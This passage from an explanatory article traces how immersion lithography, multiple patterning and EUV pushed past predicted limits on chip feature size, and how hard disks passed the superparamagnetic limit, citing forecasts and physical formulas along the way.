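Its replacement was immersion, which fills the gap between the last lens and the wafer with water. According to *Immersion lithography* (2008), engineers had proposed this several times since the 1980s but had almost forgotten it by the end of the 1990s. Interest revived in 2001, when Switkes and Rothschild suggested using a liquid to extend 157-nanometre printing. The next year they reported on purified water with 193-nanometre light.

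Water helps because light travels more slowly in it and has a shorter wavelength. Its refractive index at 193 nanometres is 1.44, so the wavelength in the water is 193 / 1.44, or 134 nanometres. Engineers usually keep the wavelength in air in the formula and count the gain as a larger aperture:

NA = n × sin θ

Here θ is the angle of the outermost rays in the liquid. When sin θ is 0.93, the numerical aperture is 0.93 with air in the gap and 1.34 with water, so the limit of 1 applied only to air.

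The frequency of the light stays the same in water, so the laser, lens materials, masks and resist chemistry could largely stay the same too. In *Immersion & EUV Lithography*, Lin compares immersion's effective wavelength of 134 nanometres with the 157 nanometres that chipmakers had been struggling to reach under the rival plan, and adds that immersion had no problem with calcium fluoride.

Lin, by then at TSMC, did much to persuade them. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *ArF immersion scanner*, TSMC proposed immersion at a conference in 2002, and Nikon also proposed it. In July of that year Lin told a workshop on 157-nanometre lithography that 193-nanometre light with water was more likely to succeed, and he then pressed the machine makers to switch. By December more than 100 specialists at another workshop wanted to know within six months whether immersion was feasible,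 according to Semiconductor Digest (2002).

Like Lin, ASML worked on immersion. *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law* (Hofman, 2023), a company history, traces that work to a conference in December 2001. ASML researcher Jan Mulkens heard colleagues there discuss adding water to rescue the 157-nanometre plan and realised that water could extend 193-nanometre printing instead. ASML had images from a prototype by autumn 2003. IEEE Spectrum's *Lithography Shootout Leaves One Technology Standing* (2004) reported that an industry forum chose 193-nanometre immersion from seven contenders in January 2004. Experts in the 1990s had expected 193-nanometre machines to be obsolete by 2006.

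The water between the lens and the fast-moving wafer causes several problems. Bubbles spoil the image, escaped droplets leave stains, and the water carries loose particles. Small changes in the water's temperature also shift the image. Lin reported a test that printed one layer of a memory chip with either a dry or an immersion machine. The immersion machine gave 72 good chips and 70 bad ones, compared with 62 and 80 for the dry machine, because its greater depth of focus outweighed the extra defects. These were development wafers, so the comparison is weak evidence of factory yields. *TSMC Verifies Fully Functional 90 Nanometer Chips Using Immersion Lithography Tools* (2004) announced that the company had working chips with 90-nanometre technology by December 2004. ASML's first immersion machine for volume production followed in 2006, with a numerical aperture of 1.2.

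The table gives the resolution limit, 0.25 × λ/NA, for each option. The limit for the 157-nanometre machine is calculated as if it had the highest numerical aperture that lens makers had reached in air.

| Light | Aperture | Finest half-pitch in one exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 248 nm in air | 0.65 | 95 nm |
| 193 nm in air | 0.93 | 52 nm |
| 157 nm in air | 0.93 | 42 nm |
| 193 nm in water | 1.35 | 36 nm |

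In 2006 Lin took 0.95 as the largest practical sine and calculated a realistic aperture limit of 1.37 for immersion in water, which has held. He hoped that denser liquids and new lens materials would raise the limit to about 1.55, but twenty years later ASML's advanced immersion machines still use water and have an aperture of 1.35, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

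### Several exposures for one layer

A machine with 193-nanometre light and a numerical aperture of 1.35 cannot project a grating with a half-pitch below 36 nanometres. Chipmakers have still used such machines to make much finer gratings by printing each layer in parts.

Suppose a chipmaker wants lines and gaps of 18 nanometres, a pitch of 36. The machine can print lines at twice that pitch, 72 nanometres, and the lines can be narrow because the limit applies only to their spacing. The chipmaker prints every second line, etches the pattern into a layer underneath, coats the wafer with fresh resist, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Each exposure stays within the limit, and the finished layer has half the pitch of either image.

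The etching between the exposures is essential. If both exposures went into the same resist, the bright stripes of the second would fall on the dark stripes of the first, so every point would receive the same total light and no lines would appear. Levenson, later the editor of a lithography magazine, distinguished between two techniques with similar names. Exposing one resist twice reached a k1 of 0.3, or about 43 nanometres. Getting below 0.25 required taking the wafer out of the machine between exposures to develop, etch and recoat it.

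Chipmakers can also double the number of lines with a single exposure, by using spacers:

1. They print lines at a pitch of 72 nanometres and coat them with an even film.
2. They etch straight down until the film is gone from every flat surface and remains only on the sides of the lines.
3. They remove the original lines, which leaves two thin walls of film, the spacers, where each line stood.

The spacers have a pitch of 36 nanometres. Repeating the process with them as the starting lines, which is called quadruple patterning, gives a pitch of 18 nanometres, or a half-pitch of 9. ITRS's *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0* (2015) listed eightfold patterning with 193-nanometre light among the possible ways to make lines with half-pitches below 11 nanometres.

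Spacers suit long parallel lines. Contact holes, which connect one layer to the next, are harder because they need fine spacing in two directions. The 2015 roadmap called for double patterning of holes at half-pitches of 50 nanometres and below. A half-pitch of 50 nanometres corresponds to a k1 of 0.35, the lowest that four-way illumination can reach. Splitting holes between two masks also gains less than splitting lines. If the holes form a square grid, the chipmaker can divide them like the black and white squares of a chessboard, but this increases the spacing on each mask by a factor of only 1.4. Double patterning therefore takes holes from 50 nanometres to about 36, and the roadmap called for three or four masks for anything finer. Some layouts need a third mask even at larger spacings. Lin gives the example of three holes that are all at the minimum distance from one another, so no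 two can share a mask.

According to the headline of Brueck's article, optical lithography has "no fundamental limits". This is true of the finished pattern, as long as chipmakers can keep adding steps and placing each exposure accurately enough. But the images from individual exposures never went below the two-beam floor. Brueck expected the first doubling to cost two to three times as much as a single exposure and called alignment an unresolved problem.

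Alignment matters more when a layer is made with several exposures. With one exposure per layer, a misplaced image shifts the whole layer relative to the one below, and Lin's rule of thumb allows an error of about a third of the smallest feature. With two exposures, misalignment also makes the spacing within the layer uneven. If the second set of 18-nanometre lines is 3 nanometres off, the gaps alternate between 15 and 21 nanometres. Brueck thought chipmakers would need to align the two exposures to about 1 nanometre. Hofman writes that alignment then replaced resolution as the critical factor in making chips smaller, and ASML redesigned its machines around it, with magnetically levitated stages and a new system for measuring their position. Tom's Hardware gives the alignment error of a current immersion machine as 1.3 nanometres.

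Spacers avoid this error because the film grows on lines that are already in place. But if those lines come out 2 nanometres too wide, the gaps where they stood are also 2 nanometres too wide, and the gaps between them are 2 nanometres too narrow. The film also wraps around the end of each line and forms a closed loop, which the chipmaker has to cut open with another exposure.

In 2007 Lin doubted that many chipmakers would adopt double patterning. He compared it to the Concorde airliner, which halved the journey time at a price few passengers wanted to pay, and thought the near doubling of lithography costs would be worthwhile only in special cases. He was again too pessimistic, as multiple patterning became routine. Semiconductor Engineering's *Single Vs. Multi-Patterning Advancements For EUV* describes chipmakers applying the same methods to EUV. Immersion machines still do most of the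 printing on TSMC's 3-nanometre chips, and ASML sold 131 of the machines in 2025. But a 7-nanometre chip can take 34 patterning steps with immersion alone, compared with nine when the chipmaker uses EUV.

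## Extreme ultraviolet lithography: changing the wavelength itself

EUV needs fewer steps because its light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, about a fourteenth of the 193 nanometres that immersion machines use. When manufacturers earlier reduced the wavelength from 436 nanometres to 193, they could still use glass lenses and shine the light through air. Neither was possible at 13.5 nanometres, so engineers had to develop a new light source, new optics, new masks and new resists at the same time.

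### From a tin droplet to the wafer

Nearly every material, including glass and air, absorbs EUV light. The machine therefore needs a vacuum, mirrors instead of lenses, and a reflective mask (Harned, Roux and colleagues, *Progress report*, 2003). In practice, engineers leave some hydrogen at low pressure to protect the mirrors from contamination (Giannopoulos, Mochi and colleagues, *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution*, 2024).

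An ordinary mirror would absorb most EUV light that struck it head-on. EUV mirrors carry 40 to 50 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, and each pair reflects a little. Each pair is about 7 nanometres thick, or half a wavelength, so light reflected one pair deeper travels a full wavelength further and comes back in step with the rest. *A Two-Mirror Faceted Projection System for EUV Lithography* (Es'kin, Ivanov and Martynova, 2026) puts the best reflectivity at about 70 per cent, so even the best mirror loses nearly a third of the light.

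No lamp or laser produces enough light at this wavelength. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes the source the company chose, in which lasers fire at up to 60,000 tiny droplets of tin a second. A first pulse flattens each droplet and a second turns it into a plasma about 40 times hotter than the surface of the Sun. The tin ions in the plasma emit strongly near 13.5 nanometres. The mirrors can pass on only a band about 2 per cent wide around that wavelength, according to *Characterization of 1- and 2-μm-wavelength laser-produced microdroplet-tin plasma for generating extreme-ultraviolet light* (2020), so the rest of the plasma's light is useless.

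Very little of the energy reaches the wafer. The lasers deliver up to 40 kilowatts, according to heise online's *EUV Lithography*, and Bits&Chips gives 600 watts of EUV light for ASML's strongest industrial source, which is 1.5 per cent of the laser power. Shintake (2024), in *Can we improve the energy efficiency of EUV lithography?*, counts four mirrors that light the mask and six that project its image, and assumes that each reflects 65 per cent. The mask is an eleventh mirror:

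600 W × 0.65¹¹ ≈ 5 W

About 5 watts would therefore reach the resist, before subtracting the light absorbed by the dark parts of the mask. Shintake estimates that generating the light takes roughly a megawatt of electricity, so about one part in 200,000 of that power reaches the resist. These figures come from different machines and give only the order of magnitude. The result also depends strongly on the mirrors' reflectivity. If each mirror reflected 70 per cent of the light, 12 watts would reach the resist.

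### How fine a single exposure can print

The two-beam floor of 0.25 × λ/NA applies to EUV as it does to other light. The finest possible half-pitch is 10.2 nanometres with the standard aperture of 0.33 and 6.1 nanometres with the High-NA aperture of 0.55. According to Es'kin and colleagues, the machines reach 13 and 8 nanometres, which correspond to a k1 of about 0.32 in both cases.

Giannopoulos and colleagues used 13.5-nanometre light to print stripes with a half-pitch of 5 nanometres at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland. They split a synchrotron beam, reflected the halves off two mirrors and let them cross on the resist, without a mask or projection optics. The beams met at an angle equivalent to an aperture of about 0.68, so the result is consistent with the floor. The result shows that a resist can record stripes this fine, but the method prints only stripes. In a vacuum the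 aperture cannot exceed 1, so the floor for a single exposure at this wavelength is 3.4 nanometres.

### Twelve years late

Research on EUV began in the mid-1980s. In the early 2000s, Hogan reported that the SEMATECH consortium was aiming for first use in 2007, although Tony Yen, its director of lithography, thought it might take until 2008 or 2009. Yen later wrote in *EUV lithography* that volume production began in 2019, with the 7-nanometre generation of chips. Giannopoulos and colleagues give the same year.

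The predicted date for EUV lithography moved repeatedly. According to SemiWiki, a 2003 forecast put it at 2009. In January 2010, the Nature Photonics article *EUV lithography* predicted volume production within three years. Only forecasts made in the mid-2010s, including one from Semiconductor Engineering, came close.

| Forecast made | Expected first use |
|---|---|
| Early 2000s | 2007, perhaps 2008 or 2009 |
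| 2003 | 2009 |
| 2010 | by early 2013 |
| Mid-2010s | 2018 or 2019 |

The light source caused most of the delay. ASML's first prototype, released in 2010, had a one-watt source. The company reached 250 watts in 2018, enough to expose 125 wafers an hour. At the same output per watt, the prototype would have needed about two hours per wafer. The 2010 forecast had allowed three years for this improvement, which took eight. Michael Lercel, who had worked at the light-source maker Cymer before joining ASML, joked that the goal of 250 watts "was always next year", according to EE Times' *ASML Claims Major EUV Milestone*.

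Earlier reports were more optimistic. The review *EUV lithography* (2006), in Comptes Rendus Physique, described source power as approaching its specification. Either that specification was far below what a factory needed, or the results did not carry over to a complete machine. ASML eventually increased the source's power by flattening the droplets before the main pulse and stopping plasma light from feeding back into the laser.

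Masks were hard to make because they had to be nearly perfect mirrors. A bump 3.4 nanometres high changes the light's path by twice that, or half a wavelength, which puts the reflected light exactly out of step with the light reflected around it. Engineers also had to switch from suction to electric charge to hold the mask, because suction does not work in a vacuum (Nanowerk, 2014). The same article still named the lack of a reliable light source as the main obstacle.

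Resists remained a problem after the source was strong enough. In January 2018, Merritt's *EUV, 7nm Road Maps Detailed* quoted the analyst Scotten Jones as saying that the main pieces were in place for 7-nanometre chips, but that resist defects were still ten times too common for 5-nanometre ones. That October, *Current challenges and opportunities for EUV lithography* placed the industry "on the threshold" of volume production but still listed source reliability and mask contamination as weaknesses.

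Experts who predicted the end of optical lithography underestimated how far engineers could improve existing machines. The industry also overestimated how quickly it could build extreme ultraviolet machines. Together, these errors made the replacement seem more urgent and closer than it was.

### What the sceptics got right

Several of the doubts that Hogan recorded in the early 2000s proved more accurate than the official schedule. Michael Fritze of Lincoln Laboratory expected chipmakers to spend the decade on conventional optics and its extensions, and they did. Eli Yablonovitch, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, warned that halving the wavelength would cost far more than twice as much. J. Tracy Weed of the software company Numerical Technologies thought that putting fluid under the lens would be easier than making a reflective mask accurate to the atom.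 Immersion machines for volume production arrived in 2006, thirteen years before EUV entered production.

Burn Lin was also cautious. In *Sober view on extreme ultraviolet lithography* (Lin, 2006), he examined the source, masks, mirrors and resists to find which problems were most critical. Problems in these areas held EUV back for the next decade. Lin did not conclude that EUV was impossible, and he later called immersion and EUV the "two pillars" of the most advanced chips.

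Others were more pessimistic. The lithography expert Chris Mack bet a Lotus Elise sports car that EUV would miss a certain date, according to SemiAnalysis. When ASML was aiming for about 2018, IEEE Spectrum reported Mack's warning that chipmakers might never use EUV if it was delayed further. A SemiWiki writer said that EUV was "not happening."

That last prediction was wrong but reasonable. The 2003 forecast that gave 2009 for EUV also gave 2007 for 157-nanometre light, which chipmakers abandoned. For years the two programmes looked similar from outside because both were late and expensive. The main difference was probably that chipmakers could use immersion instead of 157-nanometre light, whereas without EUV they had to keep adding exposures to each layer.

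### High-NA EUV

With the wavelength fixed at 13.5 nanometres, ASML raised the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. The reflective mask made this difficult because the incoming and reflected light would overlap. Light strikes the mask at 6 degrees from the vertical and leaves at the same angle on the other side. The optics shrink the pattern fourfold, so the cone of light at the mask has a quarter of the aperture at the wafer. At 0.33 the cone spreads 4.7 degrees to each side, which is less than the 6-degree angle, but at 0.55 it would spread 7.9 degrees.

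ASML solved this by shrinking the pattern eightfold in one direction, which narrows the cone to 3.9 degrees along that axis. A mask of the same size then covers only half as much of the wafer, 26 by 16.5 millimetres instead of 26 by 33, as Cutress (2026) explains in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*. Chipmakers have to print a chip larger than that in two halves and stitch them together. The wider aperture also cuts the depth of focus to about a third.

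A senior ASML executive said in February 2026 that the High-NA machines were ready for volume production, according to Reuters' *ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026). In July, ASML announced in *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026) that Intel was using them in volume production for some layers of its Panther Lake laptop processors. Intel has qualified these layers on both High-NA and ordinary EUV machines, with matching yields. Cutress notes that Intel designed the process around ordinary EUV and could make the chips without High-NA. Intel's use of the machines therefore shows that they work in a factory, but these chips do not yet need their finer resolution.

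By September, ten High-NA machines were running at four customers and another three were being shipped or installed, according to *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (van Gerven, 2026). The machines were available 84 per cent of the time in July. ASML was aiming for 90 per cent by the end of the year and 93 per cent in the longer term. Its latest model had exposed 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests. Intel had processed more than a million High-NA wafers by September, but ASML includes machine tests and research in that total.

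Other chipmakers are moving more slowly. Samsung plans to use High-NA to mass-produce memory chips by 2028, according to ASML (2026), and TechSpot's *ASML targets 2033 for High-NA EUV with larger masks* (2026) reports the same target year for SK Hynix. TSMC intends to start volume production with High-NA in 2030.

TSMC and ASML also launched an initiative in September to replace the industry's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones, which would remove the need for stitching. They want a pilot line by 2031 and machines ready for advanced production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target* (Huang, 2026) gave the same dates in November. ASML's technology chief told Reuters that the larger masks would raise productivity by 40 per cent. The dates are best read as targets because the first EUV schedule slipped, and especially since mask makers and other suppliers also have to change their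 equipment.

An even wider aperture would need more reflections in a conventional design. *High-NA In-Line Projector for EUV Lithography* (2025) describes a projector with an aperture of 0.7 and twelve reflections, which would pass only 1.4 per cent of the light. Es'kin and colleagues propose two mirrors made of many flat facets, with an aperture close to 1, but have tested this only in simulations. Shintake proposes a smaller aperture of 0.2 and far fewer mirrors. This design would deliver 13 times as much light to the wafer, but its finest half-pitch would be 24 nanometres.

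### Random errors

Light arrives as separate photons, and their number varies at random from one spot to the next. If a spot absorbs N photons on average, the number typically varies by √N, which is a fraction 1/√N of the average. Each EUV photon carries 92 electronvolts, about 14 times as much as a photon of 193-nanometre light, so the same dose of energy contains about a fourteenth as many photons. Chipmakers have not raised the dose in proportion, as Lee (2021) points out in *Quantum electrodynamical formulation of photochemical acid generation*, so the relative variation is larger than it used to be.

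Suppose a resist needs 30 millijoules of EUV light per square centimetre, which is about 20 photons per square nanometre, and absorbs a fifth of them. Shintake writes that mass production of processors requires fewer than 3 in 100 billion contact holes to fail. The last column of the table gives the shortfall in light expected in about that fraction of square holes.

| Hole width | Dose | Photons absorbed | Typical variation | Shortfall in one hole in 33 billion |
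|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 nm | 30 mJ/cm² | 1,600 | 2.5% | 16% |
| 10 nm | 30 mJ/cm² | 400 | 5% | 31% |
| 10 nm | 120 mJ/cm² | 1,600 | 2.5% | 16% |

Halving the width doubles the variation, but the number of failures rises much faster. If a hole stays closed whenever it absorbs at least a quarter less light than average, about one in ten million of the 10-nanometre holes would fail at the lower dose, more than 3,000 times the permitted rate. The 20-nanometre holes would almost never fail. This may be what Mack meant when he told SemiAnalysis that random errors are growing "exponentially" relative to feature size.

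Random variation also roughens the edges of lines, and the resist adds to this variation. Many resists contain scattered molecules that release acid after exposure, and a small feature may have too few of them by chance. *A Comparison of the Spatial Statistics of Random and Defined-Sequence Photoresist Films* (2024) describes a trade-off between resolution, edge roughness and sensitivity. A more sensitive resist needs less light, so the machine runs faster, but the pattern depends on fewer photons. For years chipmakers wanted sensitive resists to make up for weak light sources, and those resists made the random errors worse.

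The 1/√N rule is a law limit on how evenly ordinary light can expose a resist, but it does not set a smallest feature size. Quadrupling the dose makes up for halving the width, as the last row of the table shows. With the same source, the exposure then takes four times as long. In practice, then, photon noise forces a trade-off between feature size and speed, which ultimately makes it a cost limit.

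A stronger source can restore the speed. In April 2025, ASML demonstrated 1,000 watts, four times the power of 2018, by shaping each of 100,000 droplets a second with two small laser pulses before exploding it with the main one. If chipmakers used the whole increase to raise the dose, they could halve the width of a hole once without slowing exposure or increasing photon noise. ASML instead expects the extra power to raise output to 330 wafers an hour by 2030, according to heise online. CGTN (2026) reported that the company sees a fairly clear path to 1,500 watts and no fundamental obstacle to 2,000.

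Adding more light does not make the molecules in the resist more evenly distributed. To address this, researchers are studying resists made from polymers with a fixed sequence, which let chemists control where the light-sensitive parts sit along each chain. Shintake suggests avoiding the problem by printing more widely spaced lines with a smaller aperture and using several exposures to fill the gaps.

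## The superparamagnetic limit and the hard disk densities calculated from it

Hard disks have a similar problem with random variation, but it comes from magnetic grains instead of photons. A drive stores data in a thin magnetic film on a spinning disk. The write head, a tiny electromagnet, magnetises each small patch in one of two directions, and a sensor later reads the direction from the field above the patch. The film is made of separate crystals called grains, mostly of a cobalt alloy, with non-magnetic material between them. Each grain behaves like a small permanent magnet. *Advanced magnetic recording media for high-density data storage* (Fullerton, Margulies and colleagues, 2001) gives an average grain diameter of 13 nanometres for disks that held 10 gigabits per square inch. At that density a bit covers about 64,500 square nanometres, enough for several hundred grains.

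### Why denser bits need smaller grains

The write head cannot magnetise grains individually. The grains lie at random positions, so the border between two bits follows the ragged outlines of the grains along it. The fewer grains a bit has, the more this raggedness distorts the signal. Like photon noise, the resulting noise is about 1/√N of the signal for N grains, or about 10 per cent for 100 grains. *Limits of Storage in Magnetic Materials* (Silva, 2004) gives a rule of thumb of about 100 grains per bit.

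Engineers therefore had to shrink the grains along with the bits. In *The future of magnetic data storage technology* (2000), Thompson and Best of IBM explain that shrinking was also the main way to design a better drive. If engineers halve every dimension of the head, the film and the gap between them, the magnetic fields keep the same shape and strength, and four times as many bits fit on the disk. The industry had raised areal density about a millionfold since 1956 by methods close to this. But halving every dimension cuts each grain to an eighth of its volume, and heat flips smaller grains more easily.

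### How long a grain keeps its direction

A grain's magnetisation prefers to lie along one axis and can point either way along it. To reverse, it has to turn through directions that cost energy. Heat constantly jostles it, and occasionally gives it enough energy to get across. The average wait is:

Mean time to flip = t0 × exp(KV/kT)

K is the energy density that holds the magnetisation in place, and V is the grain's volume, so KV is the energy barrier. T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The grain has roughly one chance to cross the barrier in each interval t0, about a nanosecond, and the probability of crossing each time is exp(−KV/kT).

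The exponential makes the result extremely sensitive to volume:

| Grain volume | KV/kT | Mean time to flip |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 3.6 billion years |
| One half | 30 | 3 hours |
| One eighth | 7.5 | 2 microseconds |

The last row shows what happens when engineers halve every dimension and keep the same material.

The value of t0 matters much less, because making it ten times longer lowers the KV/kT needed for a given lifetime by only 2.3. Silva estimates that t0 is 0.2 to 2 nanoseconds for disk materials. Researchers at Tohoku University have since measured 4 to 11 nanoseconds in small magnets, according to Nanowerk's *First actual measurement of 'attempt time' in nanomagnets* (2026).

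A drive has to keep data for five to ten years. At a ratio of 40, the formula gives a mean time of about seven years before a grain flips, but designers use higher ratios. Fullerton and colleagues give the working rule as KV greater than 55 kT, Silva uses about 50, and Richter, Lyberatos and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamic limits of magnetic recording*, use at least 60. Designers need the margin partly because the magnetic fields of neighbouring bits can help to flip a grain. Grains also vary in size, and in a film with an average ratio of 55, a grain 20 per cent narrower than average has a ratio of about 35 and flips after three weeks on average. Drives also run warm, and *New Paradigms in Magnetic Recording* (2012) applies the ratio of 60 at 340 kelvin, or 67 °C.

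### From the rule to a density

A little algebra turns the rule into a maximum areal density. In a film of thickness d, a grain of volume V covers an area of V/d. If each bit needs N grains, and the gaps between grains are small enough to ignore, then:

Maximum density = K × d / (55 × kT × N)

Boltzmann's constant is fixed, and the temperature of a working drive can't change much. The other three quantities depend on the design. Doubling K or halving N doubles the density.

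A material with a higher K would keep small grains stable, but writing to it would take a stronger magnetic field. Silva calculated that a disk with 100 gigabits per square inch would need a writing field of 1.4 tesla. To produce that field, the head material would need a magnetisation of about 2.7 tesla, but the strongest iron-cobalt alloys reach only 2.4. Richter and colleagues call the conflict a "trilemma": low noise requires small grains, small grains need a high K to be stable, and a high K makes them hard to write.

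### The early forecasts

Thompson and Best called past attempts to predict the ultimate limits of magnetic recording "dismal failures". They cited three, which put the maximum at 2, 7 and 130 megabits per square inch. By 2000 the best drives stored data at nearly a hundred times the highest of these densities. Each time, the forecasters had mistaken the engineering difficulties they could see for the final limit. Those who predicted 2 and 7 megabits expected serious trouble within five years and no further progress after ten.

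Dudson (1969), in *Limitations in magnetic disk storage*, estimated that the size of magnetic domains, regions magnetised in a single direction, would allow at least 10 gigabits per square inch. Disks at the time held 200,000 bits per square inch, a fifty-thousandth of that. Dudson attributed the difference to practical matters such as head design, mechanical tolerances and wear. Wildmann (1974), in *Mechanical limitations in magnetic recording*, derived maximum densities for tapes and disks from the mechanical limits alone. Drives reached 10 gigabits per square inch around 2000.

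In a statement from about 2005, published by ScienceBlog as *Perpendicular Recording*, the disk maker Hitachi said that scientists in the 1970s had expected superparamagnetism, which is caused by heat, to stop progress at 25 megabits per square inch. Hitachi did not name the scientists. If its account is right, they had already identified the correct physical effect but calculated a limit thousands of times too low.

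### The limit of 36 gigabits

The most serious forecast came from Charap, Lu and He (1997) at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Thermal stability of recorded information at high densities*, they simulated longitudinal recording, the standard method of the time, in which the magnetisation lies in the plane of the disk. Writing takes nanoseconds but thermal decay can take years, so they simulated writing with an equation of motion that tracks how the magnetisation turns in a field, and decay with a Monte Carlo method, which uses random draws to represent the slow loss of magnetisation through heat. They calculated an upper bound of about 36 gigabits per square inch, which Thompson and Best rounded to 40.

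Charap and colleagues kept the longitudinal layout and limited the film's coercivity, the field needed to reverse its magnetization, to what available heads could write and acceptable noise would allow. In the density formula, this roughly means keeping K and N within the limits of existing technology. But they generously assumed that heads could resolve bits as small as the calculation required.

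The physics behind the limit was sound. Fullerton and colleagues describe an IBM demonstration at 35 gigabits per square inch, almost exactly at the predicted limit, with grains 8.5 nanometres wide. The film was still very stable, but when they thinned it by less than half, its projected signal loss over ten years rose above the 10 to 20 per cent that designers could usually accept. They extrapolated those losses from much shorter measurements, so the exact figures are less certain than the sharp rise.

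Longitudinal drives had passed 100 gigabits per square inch by about 2005, according to Hitachi, which is nearly three times the 36-gigabit limit calculated for that method. Evans, Chantrell and colleagues (2011), in *Thermally induced error*, attribute this to advances that Charap and colleagues had not anticipated in error correction and in the mechanics that position the head. Better error correction lets a drive tolerate a noisier signal, and so use fewer grains per bit. Thompson and Best gave a figure of a few hundred grains per bit in 2000, and Richter and colleagues gave 10 to 20 in 2012. Going from 300 grains to 15 would by itself raise the maximum density twentyfold. The 36-gigabit figure was therefore a method limit, although the formula it came from describes a real physical effect.

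### Why Thompson and Best expected slower progress

Thompson and Best knew how badly earlier forecasts had failed, but they still predicted trouble within five years and fundamental problems within ten. They considered these problems more fundamental than the earlier ones for three reasons. Heat could erase the energy stored in a grain regardless of the drive's mechanics. The gap between head and disk was only about ten atoms wide. And magnetic materials take a few nanoseconds to switch, which would make it harder to keep increasing write speeds.

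They nevertheless expected longitudinal recording to reach 100 to 200 gigabits per square inch, because engineers had never shrunk drives in strict proportion. They looked at how much room was left in each quantity that the simple calculation held fixed:

- Materials had become steadily harder to demagnetise, which raised the stored energy density. Thompson and Best thought a further increase of two to four times was possible before write heads became the obstacle.
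- Bits were about 16 times as wide across the track as they were long. Most of the noise comes from grains at a bit's edges, so a squarer bit, with a ratio of 4 to 1, could have grains of about twice the diameter for the same noise. At the same film thickness, that quadruples V.
- Better error correction could double the density, at the cost of more complex electronics and less efficient storage of small records.

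They thought perpendicular recording, which orients the magnetisation at right angles to the disk surface, might raise the density beyond this range by a factor of two to four, and storing each bit in a single grain might raise it by a factor of ten. They were less confident about the rest of the drive. A density of a terabit per square inch would require a gap of about 2 nanometres between head and film, roughly the size of one molecule of the disk's lubricant.

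They also had an economic reason to forecast slower growth. Areal density had grown by 60 per cent a year since 1991, and they suspected that this was partly because IBM had chosen to compete mainly through technology. They wrote that without IBM, the industry might have competed on cheaper design and manufacturing and advanced more slowly.

### How their forecast fared

The density forecast was good. Silva reported that commercial drives were approaching 100 gigabits per square inch by 2004, and Hitachi expected longitudinal recording to become unreliable much beyond 120. Those densities are at the lower end of Thompson and Best's range, and drives reached it on the schedule they gave. Perpendicular drives went on sale in 2005, according to the Computer History Museum's *2005*.

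Growth slowed but did not stop. Density was doubling every year around 2001, but *Thermally Assisted Magnetic Recording*, from the Japanese company Fujitsu, dates a slowdown to 2002. The Computer History Museum's *2014* records that density reached 1 terabit per square inch that year. The rise from 10 gigabits to 1 terabit took 14 years, so growth averaged 39 per cent a year. At the old rate of 60 per cent, it would have taken about ten years. Seagate's current drives hold roughly 2.5 terabits per square inch, which implies growth of only about 8 per cent a year since 2014.

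Another cause besides heat was that engineers could no longer bring the head much closer to the film, according to *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014). This was the second problem on Thompson and Best's list. They had declined to make confident predictions beyond a hundred times the densities of 2000, or about 1 terabit per square inch. Growth has been much slower since drives passed that density.

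Silva looked at similar physics four years later and was far more pessimistic. He concluded that shrinking was "no longer a viable means" of improving drives, and that perpendicular recording, single-grain bits and heat-assisted recording offered "only marginal improvements". He calculated a second thermal limit, in the sensor that reads the data. Heat makes the sensor's magnetisation fluctuate, and the fluctuations grow as the sensor shrinks. He expected density to rise only threefold before reaching the maximum, from the 100 gigabits of the time to about 300, even if engineers made the sensor's response five times larger. Ten years later, drives had more than three times that density.

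More recent calculations put the limit much higher and base it on a different effect of heat. Evans and colleagues considered a disk that stores one bit per grain and is heated for writing. A hot grain can settle in the wrong direction despite the head's field, so some bits are written incorrectly. The group estimated a maximum of 15 to 20 terabits per square inch. Richter and colleagues, who included several of the same people, put it at 20 if the drive can tolerate one wrong bit in a hundred. Evans and colleagues assumed a writing field of 1 tesla, which they considered realistic for existing types of head. In their formula, doubling that field would raise the maximum density by about 60 per cent.

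## How hard disks passed the superparamagnetic limit

Seagate's current drives store data at more than fifty times the 36 gigabits per square inch that Charap and colleagues calculated as the limit in 1997. Disk makers still faced the trilemma of low noise, stable grains and a film that a head can write to, but they gradually eased these demands. They made grains taller instead of wider, redesigned the head and disk to strengthen the write field, and finally heated the disk to lower the energy density K at the moment of writing.

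### Taller grains and squarer bits

Thickening the magnetic film makes narrow grains taller and therefore more stable, but in longitudinal recording it also leaves room for fewer bits along the track. Neighbouring bits magnetised in opposite directions meet head to head and repel each other, which blurs the border between them. According to Fujitsu's *Thermally Assisted Magnetic Recording*, the width of the pulse that a border produces in the read head is roughly proportional to the film's magnetisation times its thickness, divided by its coercivity, so a thicker film produces wider pulses.

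From 2001, disk makers avoided this trade-off by splitting the magnetic film into two layers separated by a very thin film of ruthenium. The ruthenium couples the layers so that their magnetisations point in opposite directions and partly cancel. If the upper layer is 16 nanometres thick and the lower one 4, together they have the magnetisation of a film only 12 nanometres thick. The borders therefore stay sharp, but each grain in the upper layer has a third more volume than it would in a 12-nanometre film. If that raises the stability ratio KV/kT from 45 to 60, a grain takes on average about three million times longer to flip.

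Making bits squarer also helped. According to the IEEE Magnetics Society's *The Evolution and Revolutions in Disk Drive Recording*, an American research project led by Mark Kryder of Carnegie Mellon University confirmed Charap's problem and proposed ways to delay it to about 100 gigabits per square inch. The main one was to increase the number of tracks per inch faster than the number of bits along each track. Manufacturers followed this advice for decades. *Mass Capacity Storage in an AI Era* (Trantham, 2026) gives the size of a bit as 803 by 80 nanometres at 10 gigabits per square inch and 21 by 10 nanometres at 3 terabits per square inch. The width therefore fell 38-fold and the length only eightfold.

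### How perpendicular recording works

In perpendicular recording, neighbouring bits magnetised in opposite directions stabilise each other, like two bar magnets standing side by side with opposite poles together. The film can therefore be thicker without a second layer to cancel part of its magnetisation.

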